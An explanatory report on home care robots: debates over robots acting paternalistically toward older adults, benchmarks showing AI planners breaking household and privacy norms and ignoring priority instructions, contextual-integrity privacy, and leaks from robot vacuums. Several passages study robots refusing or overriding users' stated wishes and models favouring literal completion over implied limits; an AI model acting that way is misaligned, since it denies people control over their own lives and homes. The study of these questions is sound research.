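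Liedo argues that home robots should never act paternalistically towards competent older adults. She developed the argument for ROB-IN, a Spanish project to build a robot for older people who live independently. It runs as follows:

1. The robot's users are competent adults, and their age is no reason to think otherwise. They are therefore entitled to decide about their own well-being, even if they sometimes decide badly.
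2. Where paternalism is acceptable, it depends on a certain kind of personal relationship. A relative may forbid a child to eat more sweets, but a stranger in the street has much less right to do so.
3. A robot cannot have such a relationship with its user.
4. The user still has relatives, doctors and carers, who can deal with any conflict between autonomy and well-being.
5. So the robot should not act paternalistically without human supervision.

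The first premise is the most secure, but it counts against human paternalism too. If the father is competent, his daughter needs a good reason to hide the salt. Liedo uses the second and third premises, taken from the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, to argue that a robot would need an even better reason.

One objection to the second premise is that a stranger may surely pull someone back from the path of a bus. A defender can reply that this person hasn't seen the bus and doesn't want to be hit, so the stranger isn't overriding a decision. By the same reasoning, a robot may stop the father from sprinkling rat poison he has mistaken for salt, but not from using real salt against his doctor's advice.

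The fourth premise fails when nobody answers the phone. At three in the morning, a robot may have to act before a relative or doctor can take over, and doing nothing is also a choice that somebody programmed in advance.

The words "without human supervision" also make the conclusion weaker than it first appears. Liedo allows a robot to take part in a person's paternalistic act, which should then be judged by the standards for human behaviour. If the daughter tells the robot to hide the salt, the question is whether she has the right to. It is less clear whether she is still supervising the robot if she chose the setting in March and it hides the salt in October. Unless someone reviews such settings, a robot could keep overruling a competent man for months because of one decision.

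Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, also put autonomy first, but they make exceptions for serious harm. They wrote for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot for frail but mentally able older people who live alone. The other values in their framework are independence, enablement (having the means to pursue one's goals), safety, privacy and social connectedness. They argue that people keep the right to make their own mistakes in old age. If a woman would rather risk a week of bruises than use her walking frame, the robot should let her, and she should be able to switch off its reminders.

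The clearest exception is when a person asks a robot to drop them from a balcony. Sorell and Draper think the robot should refuse even if the person has competently decided to die, because it normally couldn't tell whether the decision was competent. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution when the harm would be irreversible, but a poor reason to overrule someone about eating salt, because the robot can't tell that the decision is incompetent either.

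The two positions are closer than they look, because a robot that refuses to drop someone from a balcony is declining to take part, which isn't obviously paternalism in Dworkin's sense. They differ more over a mentally able person who is in serious danger and doesn't want help. Sorell and Draper would sometimes let the robot call for help anyway, while Liedo would leave that decision to people.

### What older people and carers said about disobedience

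Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, asked whether a robot may refuse a command to keep someone active. They drew on the same 21 focus groups, which by their count included 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 37 professionals. The groups discussed Marie, a fictional 78-year-old with leg ulcers that heal better if she moves around. She ignores the robot's suggestions to walk to the window and has it bring her water, although her nurse wants her to go to the kitchen with the robot.

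Most of the older participants thought that Marie should stay in charge. One said, "if they say 'no' it should be 'no'". Informal carers and professionals largely agreed, though some professionals wanted exceptions for safety. All three groups found reminders useful if they did not become nagging. One participant objected to a robot that would tell her to walk in the middle of a thrilling film. Views were more divided on whether a robot should push people towards healthier habits.

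If the robot always fetches the water, Marie may lose the strength to fetch it herself, and so have fewer choices next year. But if the robot refuses, she may go without. Nobody had an easy answer to this. Both older people and informal carers raised the danger of dehydration, and Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to give in, so refusing isn't much use for making someone walk.

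Some participants thought that if Marie had agreed to have a robot meant to keep her moving, she should put up with being told to move. Holding her to that agreement respects her autonomy only if she understood the terms and can change her mind, as a person can dismiss a physiotherapist who has become unbearable. Some informal carers suggested taking the robot away from a user who ignored it, but as Sorell and Draper point out, she would then lose all its other functions too, so someone who depends on it for drinks might agree to almost anything to keep it.

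Participants' answers also depended on how they saw the robot. Draper and Sorell found that people who saw it as a servant expected it to obey. In discussing whether it should help a man gamble online, one woman compared it to a nurse, whom she wouldn't expect to propose a game of poker. A robot that fetches, reminds and monitors plays several of these roles in a day, so "obey the user" and "act like a nurse" can both seem right and still conflict.

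The focus groups support giving priority to autonomy, but they did not test Sorell and Draper's framework independently. The same two ethicists led the analysis and searched the transcripts for the six values they had already proposed, although they also looked for new ones. Of the participants, 79% were women. The groups also discussed invented cases, and someone who defends Marie's right to ignore a robot in a discussion might feel differently after changing her dressings for a month.

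### A refused pill

Suppose the father leaves his evening tablet on the table. The robot can't tell whether he forgot it or decided not to take it. A reminder helps it find out, because if he forgot, he will probably take the tablet.

If he says no, the robot should normally stop there under both philosophical positions. Sorell and Draper suggest that when a healthy older person misses a tablet, sensors should alert that person rather than a carer elsewhere, which leaves the person free to take it or not. The robot could ask once for a reason, because if the tablet makes him feel sick, his doctor could change it. Repeating the question every ten minutes would wear him down without giving him a better reason to take it. Switching off his television until he swallowed the tablet would be coercion, and the focus groups disliked even milder pressure from a robot.

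Reporting is more contentious, partly because it also affects privacy. Participants had few objections to health professionals seeing information they needed for treatment, but worried more about relatives seeing it. One informal carer in France thought the doctor had to know if a patient was not following a prescription. Liedo recommends giving users a high level of control over what either group sees.

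The danger also depends on the drug. Missing a vitamin hardly matters, while missing several doses of some heart medicines can be dangerous. The best time to settle this is before he refuses anything. He and his doctor could agree which medicines matter, how many missed doses should trigger a message, and who should receive it. If he refuses any such arrangement, the robot has no good reason to report a single missed dose.

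### A fall he wants to keep secret

In another of the focus groups' cases, Louis, who is 75, falls about once a week and can usually get up with the robot's help. One day he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law had to take turns staying with him. They now want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls, but he refuses because he doesn't want them rushing round every time.

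Here the predominant view in every focus group was that safety came first and the robot should summon help even if he objected. The most common compromise was to give him time to get up before the robot called. He could adjust the delay within narrow limits and choose whom the robot would call, but he could not turn the alert off. Participants did not agree on how long the delay should be. One professional suggested that the robot call after he had been in the same spot for ten minutes.

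If a care robot waits ten minutes after a man falls and alerts his family only if he still can't get up, it can get him help without reporting every fall. He may want to keep his growing frailty to himself. If he falls every week but fails to get up only twice a year, the delay would reduce the alerts from 52 a year to two. He would spend at most ten extra minutes on the floor each of those two times. An immediate alert still makes sense if he has hit his head or doesn't respond.

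This arrangement does override Louis's stated wish. Liedo's argument would count against a robot that imposed it on its own initiative, but less clearly if Louis had agreed to it with his family and carers. The arrangement can also be justified without paternalism, because his daughters-in-law lost several days as a result of his long wait on the floor. But that gives them a claim only to information that affects the care they provide. The focus groups did not think it entitled informal carers to control how he lived, even if he was gambling away their inheritance.

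### When the person's wishes change

Both positions assume that the person can make their own decisions, which is no longer true once dementia takes away that capacity. Liedo thinks people who have lost it are no longer suitable users for this kind of robot, and Sorell and Draper write about people without cognitive impairment. The focus groups were willing to give less weight to a person's choices as their mental abilities declined, especially when those choices were risky. But the study recruited older people without cognitive decline, so people with dementia did not give their own views.

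The capacity to make decisions rarely disappears all at once. A woman with dementia may no longer be able to judge whether it is safe to walk to the shops at night, but still know that she wants the blue cardigan. Suppose she always wore grey while she was well, and the robot learned to put out grey clothes. If she now reaches for the blue cardigan, the robot should give it to her, because her choice harms nobody and her old routine is no reason to correct her.

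A wish with serious consequences is harder to handle. Shortly after her diagnosis, she asked her family never to let her go out alone at night. At two in the morning, she is standing at the front door in her coat, angry that the robot is in the way. There is a strong case for following her earlier wish because she understood the danger when she expressed it. But she is the one who is frightened and angry now, and she could not have known beforehand exactly how this would feel. She may also have a reason to leave that the robot hasn't recognised, such as smoke in the kitchen.

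A robot that blocked the door could hurt her or trap her in a fire. Reminding her of an agreement she no longer remembers might only upset her more. The robot could instead turn on the lights, ask where she is going, offer to make tea and call whoever is on duty that night. If she goes out anyway, it should tell that person at once. Her family would have to agree on the arrangement beforehand, with her help for as long as she can give it, and review it as her condition changes. They would also need to make sure someone answers the phone at night.

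## Do AI models follow household rules that nobody has stated?

Suppose the woman has just told the robot in the dining room to clear the table, and nobody has told it to leave the father's letter alone. To follow this unspoken rule, the robot's planner must have learned that people don't move each other's post, identify the paper on the table as the father's post, and leave it there. A researcher can test whether a model has learned a rule by asking it to state or judge the rule. To test whether the model recognizes when the rule applies and follows it, the researcher has to give it a different task during which the rule comes up.

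A planner can fail at any of these steps, so the probabilities multiply:

P(follows the rule) = P(knows it) × P(notices that it applies) × P(acts on it)

Suppose a planner knew 95% of a home's rules, noticed 40% of the occasions when the rules it knew applied, and acted on 70% of those it noticed. It would follow the home's rules only about 27% of the time, but it could still do very well on a test that only asked what the rules were.

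### The same goal with and without a hint

Each of the 550 simulated scenes in *NormAct* has an ordinary goal that a planner can reach with or without breaking a norm. In one type of scene, a friend asks for help finding his ball, which is in a bedroom with an open door. The planner can tell him where the ball is, which keeps the norm, or walk in and pick it up, which breaks it. The researchers made 50 scenes for each of the eleven task types by changing the positions of people and objects, the viewpoint and the background. They also checked that every scene had a way to reach the goal without breaking the norm.

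The planner receives a first-person picture, a copy with each object numbered, and a fixed list of actions, such as knocking on a door, speaking to someone or taking an object. It writes a plan, sees what happens, and can continue for up to three rounds. Only its actions are scored, so a planner that writes about privacy but enters the bedroom anyway still fails.

The team tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene with three levels of hint. With no hint, the models received only the goal, such as going to a bin across the road. The second level added a broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules." The strongest hint was the rule itself, such as to use the crossing.

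| Hint | Norm kept | Norm kept and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Rule stated | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without a hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials. The most common outcome, in 779 of 1,650 trials, was that they reached the goal but broke the norm.

If planners are as likely to follow a norm they identify themselves as one stated in their instructions, these figures imply that the planners identified the norm unprompted in roughly 39% of trials (24.7 ÷ 63.8). The true share may be lower, because a planner can follow some norms by accident.

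Stating the rule changed the kind of mistake as well as the number. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the failures. It labelled 47.3% of trials without a hint as showing no sign that the planner had recognised the norm, compared with 12.5% when the rule was stated. The share in which the planner sacrificed either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. These shares are approximate, since a human checker agreed with 97 of 120 labels and could see the model's label while deciding.

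### Rooms, belongings, taps and dishes

The averages combine household and public rules, but hints affect compliance with the two differently. The table shows how often the three planners followed the norm in five household tasks and two public ones.

| Task | No hint | Broad reminder | Rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a private room | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Leave a friend's belongings alone | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
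| Turn off a running tap | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Put the mop back | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Wash a used dish | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Cross the road at the crossing | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Wait in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |

On average, stating the rule raised compliance from about 16% to 63% in the household tasks, but only from 23% to 35% in the public tasks. The smaller gain in the public tasks may be due to the planners' limited commands rather than to their giving those rules less weight. They could walk to an object but had no command for walking to a chosen point, which may have made it hard to route themselves over a crossing.

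Both zeros came in tasks where the norm calls for tidying up after the goal has been reached. In the mop task, the planner is told that the floor is dirty and that it should take a mop and clean it. In the dish task, the goal is to eat some bread. The trial ends once the planner judges that its task is complete, so a planner that treats the instruction as the whole job will stop before putting the mop away. In a home, somebody else would have to put it away every time, though the family could fix this with a standing instruction to put things back.

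The belongings task has the opposite problem. A thirsty visitor to a friend's house should ask for a drink rather than take one. The scoring counts the norm as kept whenever the planner takes nothing, so a planner that did nothing would score 100%. With the rule stated, no planner took anything, but in about 41% of trials the planner never asked for a drink either. A household robot that behaved this way would leave the father's letter alone, but it would also fail to deal with the dirty cups.

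### Seeing that a rule applies

*NormAct* gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help with the same scenes to investigate whether planners have difficulty because they don't know the norms or because they don't connect them with the scene.

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached | Norm kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
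| A small model's guess at the norm | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A person's description of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The planner received the five social norms that best matched its task and surroundings, from a database of more than 150,000, but they hardly helped. Describing the relevant facts, such as a marked crossing between the planner and the bin, helped almost as much as stating the rule. Gemini could evidently supply many of the norms itself once someone had pointed out what mattered in the picture.

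The comparison has two weaknesses. Nobody checked separately whether the retrieved norms were relevant, so better retrieval might have helped more. Some of the descriptions also included guidance as well as facts. The bedroom description included an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the door was open, which is close to stating the norm. Even the purely factual descriptions came from people who knew the rule and chose the facts it depended on, while a robot would have to choose those facts itself.

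The researchers trained NormPredictor, the small model in the table, on 1,100 generated pictures to describe a scene and name the norm that applies. It named the right norm in 67.3% of the test scenes and in 94% of the bedroom scenes. But when Gemini used its advice in the bedroom scenes, it both kept the norm and reached the goal in only 16% of them. Gemini still had to find a way to help the friend without entering the bedroom, which is harder than identifying the rule.

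Shen, Li and Li (2025), in *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, found a similar gap with a simpler task. Their test, EAPrivacy, has more than 400 scenarios in four tiers of difficulty. Models read a formal list of objects and positions, along with lines of text describing what a robot would see and hear, but get no pictures. The study tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025, counting different reasoning settings separately. They include GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the scores describe an earlier generation.

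In the first tier, a model has to list the sensitive objects on a surface that holds one, such as a passport or a social security card, among other items. On average, the models found it in 63.9% of cases with three other items and in 52.0% with 30. Shen and colleagues also gave six versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 the same items as a plain list. With 30 items, these models found the private object 91% of the time in the list, but only 57% when they had to work out from the formal description what was on the surface. They could recognize a social security card as private, but often failed to pick it out from the other objects in the description.

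Some of the errors probably came from the wording of the request. Fourteen of the 16 models tended to read "sensitive" as dangerous or fragile, and listed knives and glass cups. The word is vague and that reading is reasonable, so asking for private things might have produced better answers.

### The gift on the desk

The third tier of EAPrivacy tests whether a model leaves a private object alone, after earlier testing whether it recognises one. In one scenario, a husband has hidden a present for his wife under a notepad. The robot has picked up signs of the surprise, and then somebody tells it to move everything to another place. A thoughtful helper would move the rest and leave the present hidden. Each model wrote a full plan and, separately, chose among three actions, two of which left the secret object alone.

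| Model | Plans that disturbed the secret object | Correct choices among three actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 78% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning off | 78% | 49% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 98% | 66% |

GPT-5 never made the wrong choice when it was given a list of options, but more than three-quarters of the plans it wrote itself disturbed the object. A test that only offered options would have missed this problem. A robot in a home has to make its own plans, without a list that includes "leave the present where it is".

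Across all 16 models, between 71% and 98% of plans disturbed the object. The plans also did poorly at clearing the desk, so the violations were not a tradeoff for finishing the task. Most models completed almost none of the task without a violation, and the best completed 21%. Several also tried to grasp objects that were underneath something else, which is a failure of physical reasoning rather than social understanding. The scoring is also strict, because touching the present counts as a violation even if the robot would have hidden it somewhere safer.

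More reasoning did not reliably help. With reasoning on, Qwen3-30B disturbed the secret object more often but also completed 21% of its task, up from 0%. The extra steps may have made it better at carrying out the order as written. Shen and colleagues similarly suggest that longer reasoning can lead a model to favour literal completion over implied limits.

The second tier changes the circumstances around an action. For example, starting to clean is fine in an empty room but not during a private meeting. Given three options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the one human raters preferred on 59% of questions, GPT-5 at high effort on 41%, and GPT-4o on none. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of only 22 questions, in which case a single answer would move a score by about 4.5 percentage points. The models also rated actions from 1 to 5,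 and the closest was off by 1.32 points on average, while individual human raters differed from their group's average by 0.61.

The models did much better in the fourth tier, where respecting privacy would mean ignoring an emergency or another serious matter. For example, a robot that hears a cry for help from the flat next door should alert someone. Models chose the better of two actions in 89% to 100% of these cases. The signs were hard to miss, and at least four of the five raters agreed on every answer. Current models may therefore be most dependable in rare, serious situations and least dependable in ordinary ones, such as finding a present on a desk.

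### Telling a model what to put first

A family might try to correct such behaviour with a general instruction, such as "put privacy first". Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, tested whether this works. They showed 8,707 pictures of homes to ten vision-language models used in robotics. Each picture came with a task for the robot and a list of possible actions, about seven on average. In one picture, water has spilled in the hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor, which puts safety first, or try to comfort her. The actions are labelled according to the same ten norms that people in the United States and China rated in the survey described earlier.

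The researchers first let the models choose freely, and summarised the choices by giving each norm a weight w:

P(norm i wins over norm j) = w_i ÷ (w_i + w_j)

If safety had a weight of 3 and privacy a weight of 1, an action that put safety first would win 75% of comparisons with one that put privacy first. For most models, safety and accommodation (adapting to people) had high weights, while privacy and information security had low weights. These weights describe what the models tended to choose but don't show that the choices were wrong, since nobody asked people which action they would prefer. Mopping the hallway first, for example, may well be sensible if the woman is about to stand up.

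Han and colleagues then told the models which norm to put first. When a model's usual choice already served that norm, it picked a correct action 65% to 80% of the time. When the instruction went against its usual choice, it picked a correct action only 13% to 25% of the time. On average, the models were wrong in about 80% of these cases, roughly the same as if they had picked actions at random. The instruction did have some effect, because a model that always stuck to its usual choice would never have picked a correct action in these cases.

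In a separate test, understanding which norm each action served helped the models only a little. Even when a model had correctly named the norm behind an action, it followed a conflicting instruction in only 16% to 29% of cases. Replacing the general norm with the specific concern, such as protecting food set aside for someone with an allergy, raised the average from about 19% to 25%. A specific instruction such as "don't read Dad's letters" may therefore work somewhat better than a general one such as "respect privacy".

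Training made a far larger difference. After training on part of the data, one of the smallest models followed conflicting instructions in 77.8% of new cases, up from 18.0%. But the new cases came from the same process as the training data, so the model may partly have learned how that process assigns labels. The ten models also did not include the strongest general-purpose ones, which may follow such instructions better.

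### Whose answer counts as right?

AI models did much of the work of building these tests. For *Robot Values*, language models wrote the scenes, the reactions of the people in them and the labels for each action. Another model drew the pictures, and GPT-5.4-mini filtered the results. Two of the researchers checked about 100 samples from each stage and mostly agreed with the filter, but they agreed less on whether a whole scene was good enough to keep. One of them also looked through the final 10,073 pictures and removed 1,366. This review removes pictures with visible errors, such as people with three hands, but it does not show that real people would react as the language models predicted.

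In *NormAct*, GPT-4o-mini judged some of the planners' words in four of the eleven tasks, and a person agreed with it on 238 of 240 samples. The scoring is therefore fairly consistent, but it applies the researchers' rules, and some of the "violations" would be correct in other homes. For example, a friend who asks a guest to find his ball may be glad if the guest steps into the bedroom to get it, and a family that dries wet mops on the balcony would not want one put back in the cupboard.

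The human judgements in EAPrivacy came from five people with PhD-level education at one American university, who were told to apply American norms. Their ratings were close on most of the 108 actions. On the few where they disagreed, the models' ratings varied much less than theirs. A robot built on such a model might be as confident in a home that disagreed with the majority as in one that agreed.

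Answer keys are probably more reliable for cleanliness norms than for ownership norms. In SNIC, the test set from *Where Norms and References Collide*, people agreed more about cleanliness. If a cook making a salad asks for "the knife", a model that hands over the one that has just cut raw chicken has almost certainly made a mistake. A model that hands over the wrong person's mug may just have guessed differently from the majority. A general answer key also can't include a family's own rules, which matter most for ownership.

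### Newer models with the household's rules in memory

A robot can avoid some of this guesswork if it has a record of how its home works. In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models such records, including people's preferences, routines and storage arrangements. They rebuilt a real home in simulation, varied it to make 50 layouts, and gave a two-armed robot tasks in them. Three newer models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) controlled the robot by writing and running code.

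In the context reasoning tests, the robot had to touch the object that fitted what it had been told. If the user liked sweet cola but wanted no sugar, it should touch the Diet Coke and not the sparkling water. Other cases supplied rules about which waste to recycle. In the task discovery tests, the robot read a description of the household and a general request, such as preparing for guests, and had to work out which objects needed attention. In the tidying scenario, it also had to do the tidying.

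| Model | Context reasoning | Task discovery | Tidying a room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.3% | 35.2% | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.0% | 24.5% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 80.0% | 36.5% | 6.0% |

The scores in the first column reflect how well the models controlled the robot as well as how well they understood the household. When Mao and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra call on a separately trained movement model as well as its own code, its score for context reasoning rose from 38.3% to 73.3%, so much of the original shortfall must have come from trouble getting the gripper to the right can. Gemini 4 Argon was the best at finding the right object but the worst at tidying, where the robots often got stuck retrying a single action.

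GPT-6 Astra, working with code alone, performed similarly in simulation and in the real home. On matched tasks, its score for context reasoning was 45.8% in simulation and 44.2% in the home, and its score for task discovery was 38.4% in simulation and 33.3% in the home. Its average across four open-ended scenarios, including tidying, fell from 8.7% in simulation to 6.0% in the home.

These scores measure whether a robot did useful things, and only incidentally whether it left other things alone. In task discovery, it could touch at most two more objects than there were targets, which discouraged it from trying everything in reach. But a robot that opened the father's letter while tidying the table would lose no marks, as long as the cups and the rubbish ended up in the right places. The results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra would follow unstated rules more often than GPT-5.4 did. The researchers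 could test this by adding a few objects the robot should leave alone, such as a half-finished jigsaw, to their 50 layouts and counting how often it moved them.

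## What may a home robot see, remember and pass on?

When a robot looks for a cup on the table, its cameras also capture the father's letter beside it. If the robot stores the picture or sends it to somebody, it may break a household norm even if it never touches the letter.

Like other prohibitions, norms against passing on information are hard for a robot to learn by watching. They also depend on who tells whom. A father might read a letter of his aloud to his daughter at supper but be furious if a neighbour heard about it.

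### One bottle, four recipients

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity fits such cases well. It holds that people keep their privacy when information about them flows as the norms of its setting allow. Privacy in this sense is different from secrecy. A patient who shows a doctor a rash has lost no privacy, but would lose some if the doctor mentioned it at a party. Five parameters describe a flow:

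flow = ⟨subject, sender, recipient, type of information, condition⟩

The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient gets it. The type of information might be health, money or whereabouts. The condition, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle, is the terms on which the information is passed on, such as in confidence, with consent, for payment or because the law requires it. A change in any one of the five can turn an acceptable flow into a breach.

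Suppose a robot lives with a retired couple. At noon, while only the husband is home, it sees an open bottle of wine on the kitchen counter. He is the subject and the robot is the sender. The type of information starts out the same in every row.

| Recipient | A condition that could make it acceptable | A condition that probably would not |
|---|---|---|
| His wife | She asks where the wine is, because she needs it for a stew | The robot reports the bottle unasked, as news about him |
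| His doctor | He has agreed to share what he drinks while he takes a new drug | The robot adds the bottle to a routine health report |
| His daughter | He has asked her to help him stop drinking | She bought the robot and switched on alerts herself |
| The manufacturer | He has agreed to send pictures of failed grasps, and the robot has just dropped the bottle | The company keeps all footage unless he objects |

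The wife will see the bottle on the counter when she gets home at six, but the robot's record also shows that it was open at noon. If she notices the bottle herself, she can tactfully say nothing, which is harder after an alert.

A robot can also turn an observation into an inference when it passes information on. It might see an open bottle at noon and report that "he drinks during the day." In *Human-Robot Interaction Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls to Dynamic Learning*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues treat such inferences as a separate privacy problem, because a robot that reasons well can draw sensitive conclusions from ordinary surroundings.

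Those conclusions can also be wrong. Suppose that 5% of men like him have a drinking problem, that those who do leave a bottle open at noon on 30% of days, and that the others do so on 5% of days, because of a stew or last night's dinner. Then

P(problem | bottle) = (0.05 × 0.3) ÷ (0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 24%

A robot that alerted the daughter on this evidence would be wrong about three out of four men. It would be better to send her nothing, or at least to send only what it saw.

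One difficulty with the theory is that existing norms can be bad or missing. In some families a husband expects to know everything his wife does, and few families have ever had a norm about what a robot's maker may know. Nissenbaum starts from existing norms and then asks whether a new flow of information would better serve the purposes of its setting. This test works fairly well for the doctor, since most people agree on what medicine is for, but it is less help with the husband and his daughter, who may disagree about what a family is for.

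### Whose privacy do people think about?

For *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 American adults about social robots, which are built to interact with people. The online interviews took place in March and April 2024 and averaged 37 minutes. Every participant owned a smart-home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers invented a robot by combining features from five products sold on Amazon. These features included cameras, voice recognition, a map of the home and an internet connection. Participants were told they were helping a company with a real robot. The researchers raised privacy only in the last part of the interview, so any earlier privacy concerns were unprompted.

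The 19 participants considered seven situations. Four varied whom the robot was for (the participant, a child, an older relative or the whole household), and three varied its purpose (education, medicine or therapy). Bell and colleagues report ranges instead of exact counts, and they use "most" to mean 55% to 75% of participants, or 11 to 14 people.

Most participants had little or no concern about a robot for themselves, but most had at least one concern about a robot for a child. One mother worried that it would record her daughter getting changed. Another parent wanted the robot to ask permission before using a child's image. Most were comfortable with buying a robot for an older relative, and one man liked the idea of being notified if anything happened to his mother. None of the participants was 65 or older, so these answers show how people feel about having a robot watch their parents,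 and the parents might feel differently.

How a robot handled information mattered as well as the type of information. One woman was happy for a robot to remind her to take pills or check her blood pressure, but "absolutely not" for it to record the results or give advice. Both robots would deal with the same facts about her, but only the one she rejected would keep them.

About half of the participants worried that people who shared a robot with them could access their data. Only a few thought mainly of people who had not chosen the robot, such as a roommate who might feel uncomfortable around it. One participant wanted controls to stop house guests from accessing the robot. She saw guests as a danger to her privacy, though the robot would also be recording them.

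Bell and colleagues summarise other research that gives visitors more weight. In a survey of American adults, four-fifths of them parents, respondents thought a robot could be useful in shared rooms but worried about guests and children, who may not realise what it collects. In a workshop by Levinson and colleagues, six families discussed whether a robot could do various privacy-sensitive tasks. Parents and children negotiated each use separately, much as the theory recommends considering information flows one at a time.

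Nineteen interviews can't show how common any of these views are. Participants also considered the situations in the same order, so thinking first about a robot for themselves may have affected what they said about a robot for a child. One participant mistakenly expected HIPAA, the American health privacy law, to protect what a robot learned about a relative's health. HIPAA binds healthcare providers and insurers, so it doesn't cover a household robot unless one of them supplies it. The main American law on children's online privacy also has limits. It restricts what companies collect from children under 13, but not what they collect about them, so it may not cover what a robot hears when two parents discuss their son's troubles at school.

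### Pictures that reached strangers

Robot vacuums were first given cameras to help them navigate. From 2015, Roombas used an upward-facing camera to find their way by landmarks such as lamps and sofas, according to IBM. Someone later posted a picture on Facebook that a Roomba had taken of a woman on the toilet in her own home.

In 2022, MIT Technology Review traced pictures of this kind to test versions of the vacuum in the homes of people who had agreed to supply data to its maker, iRobot. Workers who labeled the images for training AI had shared some of them online. The pictures had reached these workers without any hacking, passing from the robot to iRobot and then through a contractor. The households had never heard of the workers, and their agreement covered sharing pictures with iRobot much more clearly than sharing them with the workers.

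The risk grows with the number of people who handle the footage. If each of n people leaks something with probability q, independently of the others, then

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 200 workers has an independent one-in-200 chance of leaking a customer's pictures, the chance that at least one will do so is 63%. A company that honestly promises never to sell the pictures still faces this risk, so a household needs to know how many people will see them as well as what the company intends.

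In May 2024, hackers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers, the Australian broadcaster ABC later reported. Household settings that control who may receive which information would not have prevented this, because the hackers bypassed them.

### Which humanoids have reached people's homes?

A robot vacuum sees a home from ankle height, whereas a humanoid sees tabletops and can open drawers. Far more households have ordered a humanoid than have received one. 1X began taking orders for its humanoid, NEO, on 28 October 2025 and booked out a year's production of 10,000 robots in five days, according to the company's *NEO Factory*. Each order needed a deposit of only $200. 1X has since opened a factory in California with capacity for 10,000 robots in its first year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California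 factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* (2026).

heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* describes a factory in full production, but both it and Mielnik's (2026) *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* put the first private deliveries at the end of the year. Mielnik also expected operators to steer the robot at first. None of these accounts describes a NEO at work in a customer's home.

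*NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement, promised that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night. But NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a Wall Street Journal test, according to Fortune (2025). In The New York Times' *How home humanoid robots are finally becoming a reality*, the robot walked through a dining room and kitchen by itself, but a technician with a headset and joysticks guided its hands and spoke for it. NEO's maker, 1X, has had at least a year to improve it since the Journal's test, so these demonstrations are weak evidence of what it can do now.

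Hired robots have already cleaned real homes. Three services started or came to notice in 2026:

| Service | City | Price | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau Robotics | San Francisco | $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, $100 for a single visit | An operator elsewhere controls the robot together with AI |
| Gatsby | San Francisco | $150 a visit | No cleaner in the home |
| X Square and 58.com | Beijing and Shenzhen | 149 yuan ($22) for three hours | A human cleaner works beside the robot |

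Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), which summarises the experience of one customer, a reporter who booked without disclosing their job. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat for shutting down the remote operator's equipment and did not charge. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau's operators presumably know that people turn off taps, so the robot's claw hands are a more likely cause of the dripping than ignorance of the norm.

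Tau's accounts of what its robots can do alone have changed. In July its chief executive, Alexander Koch, said that AI could not yet fully control a humanoid (ABC News, *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). In August he told CBS News that the robot did not know where to vacuum. By November his cofounder said that it could vacuum and mop without human help, though people still guided it through making beds and folding laundry. The robot may have improved, or the cofounder may have meant that it can vacuum by itself after someone tells it where.

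Gatsby reported a fully autonomous clean in May, for a customer picked at random from a waiting list. The robot worked alone in the flat for about three hours, but Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* includes a caveat about the harder parts of a job, which suggests people can step in remotely. In China, an engineer helped X Square's robot into the flat, where it used its cameras to look for places to clean while a woman called Lin did the kitchen. She found it reduced her workload "a bit". AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) describes such services as mostly a way for companies to gather data, and a novelty for customers.

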